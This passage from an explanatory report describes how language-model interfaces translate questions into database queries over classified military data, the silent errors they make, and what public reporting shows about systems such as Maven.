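# Natural-language interfaces to classified data and the problem of verifying their queries

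## What these interfaces are and what makes classified data different

A natural-language interface to a database is software that turns a question in ordinary words into a formal instruction the database can execute, then returns the result. Researchers have built such interfaces since the late 1960s. Recent ones use large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can write computer code as well as prose. These interfaces are useful to armed forces and intelligence agencies because the analyst, logistics officer or investigator who needs an answer (the operator) often cannot write the formal instruction. However, an instruction can run without error and still answer a different question from the one the operator had in mind.

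### Tables, schemas and queries

The most common kind of database stores its records in tables, with one row for each record and one column for each property. In a small invented example, a naval staff keeps one table of vessels and one table of sightings, and the current week is week 12.

Vessels:

| name | flag | type |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | home | tanker |
| Birch | foreign | tanker |
| Cedar | foreign | tanker |
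| Dogwood | foreign | cargo |

Sightings:

| vessel | port | week | day | marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | P | 12 | Monday | Secret |
| Birch | P | 12 | Monday | Secret |
| Birch | P | 12 | Tuesday | Secret |
| Dogwood | P | 12 | Wednesday | Secret |
| Cedar | P | 12 | Wednesday | Top Secret |

The schema describes the database's tables, their columns and the links between them. Here the only link is from the vessel column of the second table to the name column of the first. Working databases can have hundreds of tables, with column names that mean little to anyone who did not design them.

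An operator asks: "How many foreign tankers were in port P this week?" To get the answer someone has to write a structured query, a formal instruction that the database executes exactly as written. In SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables, a correct one is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT v.name)
FROM vessels v
JOIN sightings s ON s.vessel = v.name
WHERE v.flag = 'foreign'
  AND v.type = 'tanker'
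  AND s.port = 'P'
  AND s.week = 12;
```

The JOIN line pairs every sighting with the row for its vessel. The conditions after WHERE then discard Alder, which flies the home flag, and Dogwood, which carries cargo. The three remaining pairs are Birch on Monday, Birch on Tuesday and Cedar on Wednesday. COUNT(DISTINCT v.name) counts different names, so Birch counts once and the answer is 2. Without DISTINCT, the database counts sightings instead of ships and returns 3. It gives no warning, because the query is still valid. A silent error is a plausible result like this one, returned without warning, that answers a different question from the one asked.

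The language model writes the query, a task researchers call text-to-SQL. It receives the operator's question, usually together with the schema, and produces a query that the database then runs. In many designs the model also puts the result into a sentence, so the operator types a question, reads "Two foreign tankers were in port P this week", and may never look at the SQL. Some databases use other languages, such as Cypher for databases that store records as a network of linked points, and some interfaces have the model fill in the fixed fields of a ready-made call. The same kind of error can occur in all of them.

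### What classification adds

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure would do. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a clearance permits a person to see information up to a given level. Compartments restrict access separately from the levels. An agency may put everything about one intelligence source into a compartment, and even a person with a Top Secret clearance may not read any of it without being admitted to the compartment. The marking on a record states its level and its handling limits. For example, "SECRET//NOFORN" means that the record is Secret and that foreign nationals may not have it. Under the need-to-know rule, a person's task must also require the information.

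Two operators can therefore ask a database the same question on the same day and properly receive different answers. Cedar's sighting in the port example is Top Secret. An operator with a Secret clearance has an authorised view (the part of the database that this person may see) of four of the five sightings, and over those four the correct query returns 1. On the screen, this 1 looks the same as the 1 that a mistranslated query might have produced, and a system that explained the difference would reveal that a Top Secret sighting exists.

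Secrecy also limits the usual ways of finding mistakes. A colleague can review a query only with the right clearance and a need-to-know, and outside researchers cannot collect and publish failures from a classified system.

### From LADDER to language models

Researchers were already building systems for questions like the port question in the 1970s. SRI International, a research institute in California, built LADDER to answer questions about naval command data, with sponsorship from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Mechanical Intelligence* (Moore, Haas and colleagues, 1979) lists "Are there any foreign cargo freighters within 300 miles of Capetown?" among its sample questions. LADDER began running in June 1976, and the Naval Ocean Systems Center had a copy on one of its machines from January 1977.

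*Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data* (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978) describes three layers of software between LADDER's user and the databases. The first turned the English question into a query that named fields but ignored how the data was split into files. The second broke that query into a sequence of queries to particular files and combined the partial answers. The third located the computer that held each file, connected to it over the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) and could try a backup site if that computer crashed. LADDER stood for Language Access to Distributed Data with Error Recovery, but the errors it recovered from were failures in carrying out a query, not failures in understanding the question.

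The system could handle only a narrow range of questions. Its grammar was built around the categories of the subject, such as ships and ports, and Moore and colleagues admit that it might accept "Who is the Kennedy commanded by?" but not "Who is the Kennedy owned by?" Moving to a new subject meant rewriting the grammar from scratch. The second layer couldn't handle some requests either. If the database held several position reports for each ship, no single query in that layer's language could pick out the latest report for every ship.

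The second version of LADDER, begun in October 1977, brought two changes relevant to checking queries. It showed users an English paraphrase of the queries it had issued, which they could compare with what they meant. SRI was also working on a new front end with a "conceptual schema", a model of the subject matter separate from the database's layout, which separated what the user wanted from how to retrieve it. Versions of both ideas appear in current systems.

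Language models accept nearly any phrasing, and a developer who moves to a new database can supply a new schema instead of writing a new grammar. In older systems, a question that fell outside the narrow grammar produced no query, so the user noticed the failure. A language model will usually write some query, and a well-formed query for a misread question looks as correct as the right one.

### What is public about present use

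The clearest public example of military text-to-SQL is a research prototype described in *Democratizing Data* (Johnson and Nam, 2025). Johnson and Nam fine-tuned an open-source language model on supply and maintenance data from the Marine Corps's logistics system, so that staff without technical training could query the data in plain language. They deployed it on a single graphics processor, which is somewhat relevant to classified work because sending classified data to a commercial service may not be an option. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Because supply and maintenance records differ from intelligence holdings, the prototype is better evidence that the services want this function than of how it would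 perform on secret data.

The Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops, is used on a quite different scale. Harper reports that Mazol put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the system gathers and analyses intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Before 1 October 2026, Marine Corps units could reach Maven only through SIPRNet, the military network for information up to Secret. A new licence now covers every network on which a user has authorised access.

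Maven is also now used beyond targeting and intelligence. ExecutiveGov reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has named logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgets as further uses. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. On these subjects, people want a count or a total, as in the question about port P, and the figure depends on how somebody has defined a word like "ready".

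It is harder to say which language model Maven uses, because the model changed during 2026. For some time it was Anthropic's Claude. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters story from March, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude. By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers "months ago" and that Maven's users had tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

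Other accounts do not fit that timing. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of a BBC report of 5 October, cites several people familiar with the matter who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, and multiple sources who described it as embedded in Maven. The department itself said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a statement also carried in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. A few days later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (which anybody may download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that the users who build applications pick the model (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His list covered the whole department, so it does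 not settle which of these models run in Maven, but a single supplier now seems unlikely.

If a model translates users' questions into queries, a replacement may translate the same questions differently. Accuracy tests of the old model therefore provide little evidence about the new one until someone repeats them.

Public sources do not show how Maven translates an operator's request into a query, or whether a model writes the query at all. The closest evidence is the Reuters detail about prompts and workflows and the BBC report, whose sources said that analysts use Maven to find and organise imagery and that the data then went into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. In the BBC account, the models read data that Maven has already retrieved, after the query has been written.

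GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for AI tools, is only for unclassified work, though it is easy to confuse with these interfaces. Military Times reported that it offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, that more than 1.7 million people have used it, and that ChatGPT there is approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The portal is mainly for working with documents. One official complained to Vincent in September that it had no API through which other software could call the models. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* announced language-model tools for both the unclassified network and SIPRNet, the Secret network. It describes one of the unclassified tools as, roughly, a chat tool that works on text the user pastes in. Such a tool does not by itself provide an interface to a database.

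More detail may not be coming soon. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders, outside experts urged it to publish as its predecessor had done. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on text-to-SQL research with public databases for error rates, and on oversight reports about intelligence databases for what agencies do with their queries. Neither is direct evidence about language models that query classified data.

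### Three links and the verification problem

The interface translates the intent behind the operator's question into a query, runs the query to get a result, and describes that result in a written answer. Any of these three steps can fail even when the other two work correctly.

If the model leaves out DISTINCT, the port query returns 3. The database has computed correctly and the written answer reports the 3 accurately, so the fault lies only in the first link. If the query is right but a clerk has not yet entered Cedar's sighting, the result is 1, and the fault lies between query and result. If the query correctly returns 2 and the model writes "Two foreign tankers are in port P," the written answer claims more than the tables support, because Birch was last sighted on Tuesday and may have sailed since.

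At the second and third links, a checker has two things to compare. SQL has a defined meaning, so an auditor with the right access can run the same query over the same data on another machine and see whether the results agree. Missing data is harder to check for, but the auditor can compare the table with port logs and source reports. For the third link, a careful reader can compare the result with the sentence.

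For the first link, the query is written down, but what it should match is only in the operator's head. The typed question is imprecise evidence of that intent. "Foreign" might refer to the flag or to the owner, "this week" might begin on Monday or seven days ago, and a tanker anchored outside the harbour may or may not count as in port. The verification problem is that there is no formal statement of intent to check the query against.

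Engineers verify other kinds of software by testing or proving that a program meets its specification, a precise account of what it must do. The operator of a natural-language interface can't readily supply one. It would have to settle what "foreign", "this week" and "in port" mean, and whether to count ships or sightings. A statement that precise would already be most of a structured query, and the operator is using the interface because he or she cannot write such a query. Researchers who test text-to-SQL systems have an expert write the correct query in advance, but an operator's live question has no such query to check against.

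## How a plain-language request becomes a database query

The language model in such an interface works from a prompt, the text that the surrounding software assembles for it. Whatever the prompt leaves out, the model has to guess. Write Q for the operator's question, S for a description of the schema and M for the model. The software builds a prompt P(Q, S), and the model emits a query Y:

```
Y = M(P(Q, S))
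```

Let R be the reference query, which a human expert wrote as the correct translation. On the database D, the two should return the same result:

```
Y(D) = R(D)
```

For the port question, R is the query with DISTINCT. Whether Y passes depends partly on D. In a week when nobody sighted the same tanker twice, the query without DISTINCT returns the same number as R, but in week 12 it doesn't. A stricter definition would require the two queries to return the same result on every database the schema allows, but benchmarks usually compare results on the data they have.

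*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) uses the data itself and "evidence", meaning notes that supply background knowledge about the database, in addition to the question and the schema. It adds these inputs because a question and a list of column names are often not enough to determine the query.

A complete system usually calls the model several times. For the port question, a typical sequence looks like this:

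| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | prompt: question, today's date, earlier questions | terms to match: foreign, tanker, port P, week 12 |
| Find stored values | no prompt; a search program takes the terms | flag 'foreign', type 'tanker', port 'P' |
| Choose tables and columns | prompt: question, full schema, stored values | vessels (name, flag, type); sightings (vessel, port, week) |
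| Write the query | prompt: question, chosen part of the schema, stored values, solved examples | an SQL query |
| Repair the query | prompt: all of the above, the failed query, the error message | a new SQL query |
| Execute the query | no prompt; the database takes the SQL | 2 |
| Write the answer | prompt: question, query, result | "Two foreign tankers were in port P this week." |

### From the operator's words to stored values

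The model can interpret "this week" as week 12 only if the software puts the date into the prompt. Follow-up questions can also depend on earlier ones. *An LLM Maturity Model for Reliable and Transparent Text-to-Query* (Yu and Ray, 2024) uses a law enforcement example to describe QueryIQ, a query assistant that Yu and Ray's company built. An agent asks whether there are any records for a phone number, and then asks for the ten numbers "this person" calls most often. The model can't identify "this person" unless the second prompt includes the first question and its result.

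Other terms depend on rules that no table contains. *VTS-LLM* (2025) applies text-to-SQL to civilian vessel traffic control, where an operator may ask which ships are at risk or breaking a rule. The system uses knowledge from outside the database as well as the ship data, partly because navigation rules are local and complicated.

The model also needs information about what the columns contain. The schema lists a column called "flag" but not the values stored in it, so the model might write `flag = 'non-domestic'` when the database uses a different term, and the count would come back as 0 without any error. *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that looks for "USA" where the database stores "United States". The system it describes goes through the text columns in advance, skips those that hold only identifiers, and converts each distinct value into a vector,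 a list of numbers chosen so that values with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the system converts its terms in the same way, fetches up to five of the closest values from each of these columns, and adds them to the later prompts.

When Li and colleagues removed this step, accuracy on the development questions of BIRD, a public benchmark with 95 databases, fell from 73.5% to 71.4%.

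On a classified system, such an index needs the same protection as the tables. It duplicates text from the database, including rows that some operators are not allowed to see, and the search step copies pieces of that text into prompts.

### Choosing tables and columns

The schema-linking step picks out the tables and columns a question needs. This shortens the prompt and removes columns that might mislead the model. It can also hide parts of the schema from operators whose role does not cover them. In tests by Li and colleagues, schema linking cut the schema text from about 5,500 tokens (word fragments) to about 630.

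Li and colleagues combined three methods for finding the columns a query needs. The first asks the model to list the relevant columns, and it found 80.9% of the columns that the reference queries used. The second asks the model to write a draft query, then uses an ordinary program to extract the column names from it. This found 94.0%, and they suggest it works better because models have seen so much code in training. The third selects a column when one of its stored values almost exactly matches a term from the question. Alone it found only 18.0%, but it can catch columns with uninformative names. For example, a question about household payments needed a column called `k_symbol`, which the other methods missed but this one found through the stored value "SIPO".

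Together, the three methods found 95.4% of the needed columns. The system then adds the columns that connect the chosen tables, because the model could not write the JOIN without them. In the port example, these columns are "vessel" and "name".

At that rate, roughly one needed column in twenty is still missing. If linking drops the "type" column from the port question, the model can no longer restrict the count to tankers. A query that omits the condition also counts Dogwood and returns 3. The query without DISTINCT also returns 3, but for a different reason.

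Removing the whole linking step lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, less than removing the search for stored values did. Most of BIRD's schemas are short enough to fit whole in a prompt, so the model can do without the selection. The schemas of working databases may be too long for that. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026) worked with a software company's database, which has 13,898 fields. Their model first reads a catalogue with a one-line description and a few key columns for each table, then requests the full descriptions of the tables it has picked. If the query later fails because a table or column doesn't exist, the model goes back to the catalogue for more. But if it picks an existing table that holds the wrong data, the query runs and nothing sends the model back.

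### Writing and repairing the query

The model now writes SQL from the question, a small piece of the schema and some stored values. Many systems also give it solved examples, which are earlier questions with their correct queries. Li and colleagues use three kinds of prompt in parallel. One has the model outline the query before filling it in, one supplies solved examples, and one has the model split the question into smaller ones. At least one of the resulting queries was correct for 81.1% of the BIRD questions, compared with 78.5% for the best single kind of prompt. The system still has to choose among these queries, and it picks a correct one for fewer than 81.1% of the questions.

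The solved examples matter for classified work because only someone with the right clearance can write them. It is somewhat encouraging that when Li and colleagues chose the least similar examples instead of the most similar, the accuracy of the full system fell only from 73.5% to 73.4%. But even the least similar examples came from BIRD's own training set, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform for an agency that has no examples for its own tables.

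If the model writes `s.port_name = 'P'` but the sightings table has no such column, the database returns an error message. The software puts the message and the failed query into a new prompt, and the model writes another query. Varadharajan and colleagues sort these errors into more than fifteen classes, each with its own repair instruction, and include the history of failed attempts in the prompt so that the model is less likely to repeat one.

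This loop catches only mistakes that produce an error. The query without DISTINCT produces none, so nothing triggers a repair unless a separate rule-based check looks for that kind of fault.

Repair can also damage a correct query. The system of Li and colleagues treats an empty result as a warning sign and prompts the model to recheck its conditions. This is reasonable on public data, where an empty result often means a misspelt value. But suppose an operator with a Secret clearance asks which foreign tankers were in port P on Wednesday. The tanker Cedar was there, but its sighting is Top Secret, so the correct query over the operator's authorised view returns no rows. If the model treats this as an error, it might drop the tanker condition and return Dogwood, a cargo ship. Varadharajan and colleagues instead instruct their checking model to accept an empty result when the conditions are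 narrow, which seems the safer default for data with access rules.

### Running the query and writing the answer

A system that writes several candidate queries has to choose among them. Li and colleagues' system runs them all and groups those that return the same result. If the largest group holds more than 60% of the candidates, the system takes a query from it. Otherwise the model compares queries from the two largest groups. Suppose the system writes 24 candidates for the port question, and 15 return 2 while 9 return 3. The largest group has 62.5% of the candidates, so the system settles on 2 without further comparison. The database has run 24 queries for one typed question, and whoever designs the audit record has to decide which to keep.

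Many research systems only generate the query, but a working interface usually has to present a result as well. The software can display the table that the database returned without passing the records to the model. If the model writes the answer as a sentence instead, the result goes into its prompt, so the model and the machine it runs on handle classified records.

Varadharajan and colleagues also show results to a model, but they use it to catch clear contradictions. After the query runs, a checking model receives the question, the SQL and the first few rows, and rejects mismatches such as hundreds of rows in reply to a "how many" question. Neither 2 nor 3 would clearly contradict the port question. QueryIQ shows the user the answer, the SQL and the returned data together, though the SQL helps only users who can read it.

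### Agents that look at the data first

Some systems use database probing, in which the model queries the database before writing the final query, instead of relying on an index prepared in advance. These systems are agents, meaning the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one.

Tian and Zhang give the example of asking which orders from Californian customers shipped late in 2023. The database stores "California" as "CA" and has no column for lateness, so the query has to compare the shipping date with the required date. Their agent finds this out by running small probe queries, each limited to a few rows. In each round, the model receives a prompt containing the question, any evidence, the schema and the earlier probes with their results. It then either writes another probe or decides that it has enough information. After each probe it also summarises the findings,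 and the summary goes into the prompt for the final query. The default limit is five probes.

For the port question, one useful probe would be:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT flag FROM vessels LIMIT 20;
```

It returns "home" and "foreign". If it returned country codes instead, the model would use them to write a condition that excludes the home country's code.

With GPT-4o, probing and a rule-based check together raised accuracy on BIRD from 52.2% to 65.1%. Tian and Zhang used probing because about 41% of failures came from wrong assumptions about the database. That share is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the failures, and its classifications were correct in 88 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

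The model can learn from probing how a database stores its facts, but not what the operator meant. No query on the sightings table will establish whether a tanker anchored outside the harbour should count as "in port". Probes also bring real records into the prompt through queries the operator never asked for, so they need to run under the operator's own access rights.

### Three designs for the model's output

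So far the model has written SQL freely, so it can express anything the database can compute, including questions nobody foresaw. Yu and Ray argue that this freedom is needed because investigators' questions are too varied to prepare for and waiting for a data analyst is too slow. Their point is fair, although they have a product to sell.

The drawback is that a checker has to examine the whole query, including the tables, the links between them, the conditions and the way of counting. The query may also do more than the operator asked. In the QueryIQ example, the agent asked only whether there were any records for a phone number, but the model wrote a query that joined several tables and returned a full profile of the suspect. Yu and Ray present this as a strength, but returning the full profile could violate a need-to-know rule.

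A semantic layer takes part of this work away from the model. It is a maintained set of definitions that ties the terms of the trade to exact columns and formulas. Staff might define "ships sighted" once as the number of different vessel names among the sightings, and "foreign" as a property of the flag. The model then emits a short request in those terms:

```
measure: ships_sighted
where:   foreign = yes, type = tanker, port = P, week = 12
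```

A compiler, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, turns the request into SQL. It always inserts COUNT(DISTINCT v.name) because the definition specifies it, so the model cannot omit it.

The request can combine the defined terms in any way the compiler supports, but it can't go beyond them. If nobody has defined a ship's previous port, the layer can't answer a question about where the tankers came from. A checker still has to confirm that the model picked the right measure and conditions, since the same layer might also define "sightings", which would give 3. The definitions need checking too, but people with the right clearances can do that once instead of for every question. A wrong definition gives every operator the same wrong answer. An operator who uses "foreign" to mean foreign-owned will get a count by flag, but can look up the written definition.

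The narrowest design is a fixed menu of typed operations. Programmers write and test each operation, and the model only chooses one and fills in its fields:

```
count_ships(flag="foreign", type="tanker", port="P", week=12)
```

"Typed" means that each field accepts only certain values, so the software can reject "recent" as a week or a port that isn't on its list. A checker only has to look at the choice of operation and four fields, which even an operator who knows no SQL could read on the screen. But the system can answer only the questions the programmers anticipated. Interfaces that pass requests on to existing software seem close to this design. Air University's *Inaugural Marine Corps AI Fellowship Advances Workforce Applications* describes one such system, which a Marine developed for cybersecurity testing in classified environments cut off from other networks. The system puts several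 commercial security tools behind a single natural-language interface.

With a menu or a semantic layer, the developers also have to decide what happens when a question doesn't fit. LADDER produced no query in that case, but a language model may pick the closest operation instead. If an operator asks how many foreign tankers left port P and the menu has only `count_ships`, a filled-in call looks normal even though it doesn't answer the question. The menu therefore needs a "none of these" option, and developers need to test whether the model uses it.

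### Graph queries and the UK supply-chain tool

In a graph database, each ship and each port would be a point and each sighting a link, and the port question in Cypher would be:

```cypher
MATCH (v:Vessel {flag: 'foreign', type: 'tanker'})
      -[:SIGHTED_IN {week: 12}]->(:Port {name: 'P'})
RETURN count(DISTINCT v)
```

The query describes a pattern of points and links, and the database finds every occurrence of that pattern. Birch has two links to port P in week 12, so the pattern occurs three times, and without DISTINCT the answer is again 3. Graph databases are convenient for questions that follow chains of links, such as tracing a part from supplier to supplier, which can take many joins in SQL.

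*Making graph databases more accessible with AI* (2026), a post on the UK government's digital trade blog, describes a proof of concept for the Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme, which brings together large-scale data on supply chains. Analysts know what they want to ask, such as how a product moves through a company's supply chain, but many don't regularly use Cypher, the database's query language, so data scientists spend a lot of their time translating for them. In the prototype, a model translates the English question into Cypher, and the graph database runs the query and returns the data to the user.

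The team built a generator of synthetic data that matched the structure and size of a real graph, and used it for development and testing. An agency with classified data could do the same so that developers without clearance could work on the interface. The post acknowledges that synthetic data with the right structure may not show realistic relationships. A model could also do well on synthetic data and still mishandle the odd values and gaps in real records.

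For evaluation, the team used a tool in which one language model grades another's output, and added human reviews because they did not trust the grading alone. The post gives no accuracy figure, and the test was not meant to measure production accuracy. The post's main finding is that making sure a query matched what the user meant was harder than getting a valid query. The same question could produce different answers depending on how the model interpreted it.

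The team compared letting the system write each query freely with having it match each question to the closest query in an approved bank. They recommend using the bank for common questions and free generation for unusual or complex ones. Most of the checking then happens before anyone uses the system. The advice is sensible, but it leaves unusual questions to the less predictable method, and nobody has a familiar answer to compare those results with. It would help if the interface showed the operator which method had produced an answer.

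### Working on a closed network

An agency with classified questions can have a supplier install a commercial model on the agency's network, or it can run an open-weight model there itself. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that American officials were experimenting with the second option in classified environments, using Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI had adapted for tasks such as combat planning.

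On public benchmarks, a smaller model run locally loses less accuracy than one might expect. Li and colleagues ran open models of about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a single server with eight A100 graphics processors. Their best result on BIRD's held-out test set was 75.1%. With Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, they reached 76.6%, but they sampled fewer queries from it, so the real gap may be wider. Much of the accuracy came from the steps around the model. The same open model scored 61.7% on the development questions with a simple prompt and 73.5% with the full sequence of steps.

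However, BIRD's questions come with hints about the database, while an agency's tables contain jargon that no public model has been trained on. Yu and Ray give a sample request about "Red Force units within the training area Foxtrot-6", and place such language only at the highest of their four levels of accuracy. The tables are often as obscure as the requests. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) describes military data as scattered across many databases, which a service, an office or even a single base may have built for its own use.

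Slides from the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition & Sustainment show an SQL template for a question about a programme's budget, with blanks for the programme's name and the category of funds. The template selects only the record with the latest effective date and requires the column `budget_appns_is_ty_amounts` to be false. "TY" probably stands for "then-year", a budgeting term for amounts that include expected inflation. A model with no prior exposure to these tables could easily leave out either condition, and the query would still return a believable sum.

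The office dealt with this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. It trained T5, an older and fairly small Google model, on pairs of English requests and SQL queries. Filling in templates easily produces many such pairs, but they all follow a few patterns, so the model is trained on little else.

Johnson and Nam used the same approach in their Marine Corps prototype. They trained the model on curated records from the Corps's Global Combat Support System. They assumed that computing power would be scarce, and a single A100 processor was enough to fine-tune and run the model. This makes the method practical for a base or a deployed unit with its own small machine. They recommend combining fine-tuning with carefully written prompts, and stress that the training data must be high quality and representative of what people will ask. The prototype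 is evidence that the method is feasible, but the abstract gives no accuracy figure for judging whether its answers are reliable.

*Ship marine strategy database access using natural language* (2024), a thesis from IIIT-Delhi, describes a similar arrangement for confidential shipping data. Its author ran RESDSQL, an open-source text-to-SQL model, on a local server to limit the risk of leaks. The author fine-tuned the model on curated pairs of questions and queries, and used string matching, a simpler method than the vector search above, to improve the prompts.

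All of these projects need pairs of questions and correct queries, and specialised fields rarely have many. Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL*, found a shortage even in civilian aircraft maintenance and used a language model to generate more data. Marsh, Michaleas and colleagues, from the Marine Corps and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have combined techniques for fine-tuning models quickly on limited datasets. The shortage is worse on classified systems, because the people who write or review the pairs need to know SQL well and have clearance for the tables.

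Fine-tuning also ties a model to the tables as they were during training. If an administrator renames a column or changes what counts as "ready", the model may keep writing queries for the old version until someone retrains it. Definitions in the prompt or in a semantic layer are easier to change, since staff can edit the text the same day. This is a practical reason to combine the two methods as Johnson and Nam recommend, with fine-tuning for the vocabulary and habits of a field, which change slowly, and the prompt for the current schema and definitions.

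## How translations go wrong, and how often

The table below sorts the common mistakes of natural-language interfaces into eight classes. Each class has an example fragment that gets the port question wrong (the correct answer is 2).

| Error | Fragment | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | `v.flag = 'foreign'`, when the operator meant foreign-owned | 2, perhaps for the wrong ships |
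| Wrong column | `COUNT(DISTINCT s.day)` | 3 |
| Wrong stored value | `s.port = 'Port P'` | 0 |
| Wrong time window | `s.week = 11` | 0 |
| Missing condition | no `v.flag = 'foreign'` | 3 |
| Double counting through a join | `COUNT(v.name)` | 3 |
| Mishandled empty value | `v.flag <> 'home'`, when Cedar's flag is blank | 1 |
| Misstated answer | none: the query is correct | "Two foreign tankers arrived in port P this week" |

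None of these produces an error message. Three different faults return the same answer, 3, so an operator who doubts the number can't tell from it what went wrong.

People who write SQL by hand make many of the same mistakes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the reference queries of two public benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. Human annotators had written these queries as the correct answers, and many of the examples below come from them.

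### The errors in detail

One BIRD question refers to the "doctor's diagnosis", but the patient table and the examination table both have a column called Diagnosis, and the question doesn't specify which one to use. A query using either column would be a correct translation of one reading, so a better model can't fix this kind of error unless the operator clarifies which column they mean.

Wrong columns are often closely related to the right ones. A BIRD database of online discussions records the owner of each post in one table and the people who edited it in another. For six questions about who had posted something, the annotators wrote queries that looked up the editors instead. Such a query returns real users of the site, and nothing in the results looks wrong.

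A wrong value can be just as hard to notice. A question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but that function takes the longitude first, so the query searches around a point in north-western Ukraine.

In 2008, long before language models, the US National Security Agency made a mistake of this kind. It intercepted a "large number" of calls placed from Washington (it is unclear how many) because a programming error confused the US area code 202 with 20, the dialling code for Egypt. Gellman (2013) reported the case from internal documents in the Washington Post article *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*. The passage, reproduced in emptywheel's *An Illegal Program Sanctioned with a Rubber Stamp*, attributes the account to a "quality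 assurance" review that did not go to the NSA's oversight staff. It doesn't describe the code, but a condition such as `number LIKE '20%'` would have this effect, since it accepts any number that begins with 20. The case is only a parallel, because the NSA's program was choosing calls to intercept, not answering an analyst's question, but here too a computer carried out a valid instruction that contained the wrong value.

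Time windows tend to go wrong at their edges. Suppose the sightings table stored an exact time, and a query for week 12 of 2026 used this condition:

```sql
s.seen_at BETWEEN '2026-03-16' AND '2026-03-22'
```

The database reads the second date as midnight at the start of Sunday 22 March, so the query leaves out nearly all of Sunday's sightings. Jin and colleagues found this fault in four of Spider 2.0-Snow's reference queries. BETWEEN also includes both end values, which is wrong when the question is about values strictly between them.

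Bad documentation can lead to a missing condition. One BIRD database lists schools and school districts together, distinguished by the `rtype` column. The annotators had labelled that column "unuseful" in the schema, and five of their queries about schools left out `rtype = 'S'`. The same label could lead a model to make the same mistake.

Double counting comes from the join, which gives Birch one row for each of its two sightings. DISTINCT corrects the count, but totals are harder to repair. Suppose the vessels table also gave tonnage, and that Birch and Cedar each carried 40,000 tons. After the join, `SUM(v.tonnage)` returns 120,000 because it adds Birch twice. `SUM(DISTINCT v.tonnage)` returns 40,000 because it adds equal figures only once. To get the correct 80,000, the query has to reduce the rows to one per ship before adding. On a supply database, the same double counting would inflate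 the reported stocks of fuel or ammunition.

SQL marks an empty field as NULL, meaning that the value is unknown. A comparison with NULL is neither true nor false, and WHERE keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. This is why `v.flag <> 'home'` drops a ship whose flag nobody has entered. The effect can be much larger when an operator asks which tankers were *not* seen in port P:

```sql
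v.name NOT IN (SELECT s.vessel FROM sightings s WHERE s.port = 'P')
```

If one sighting in port P has a blank vessel name, this condition is never true and the query returns no ships. Records of unidentified ships could easily have such blanks.

In the last class, the query returns a correct result but the model misreports it. In the table, the model described ships sighted as ships that arrived, although Birch may have been in port since the week before. If a query returns 0 for port Q, the model may write "No foreign tankers were in port Q", which could be wrong if nobody was watching the port. A query that ends in `LIMIT 20` returns at most twenty rows, so a model may report twenty ships when there are more.

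Varadharajan and colleagues call silent errors "silent semantic failures", and Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) call them "deceptive failures" in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran four quite different systems on questions from Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0. The systems' accuracy ranged from 53.6% to 86.7%, but they failed on a common set of questions and made similar types of errors. Only one of the four used a large language model, so the finding may not hold for current systems. If it does, agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a query is correct than it seems.

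### Scores on public and private databases

BIRD is the benchmark researchers quote most often. According to its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, BIRD has 12,751 questions, each paired with a query, from more than 37 professional fields. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on it.

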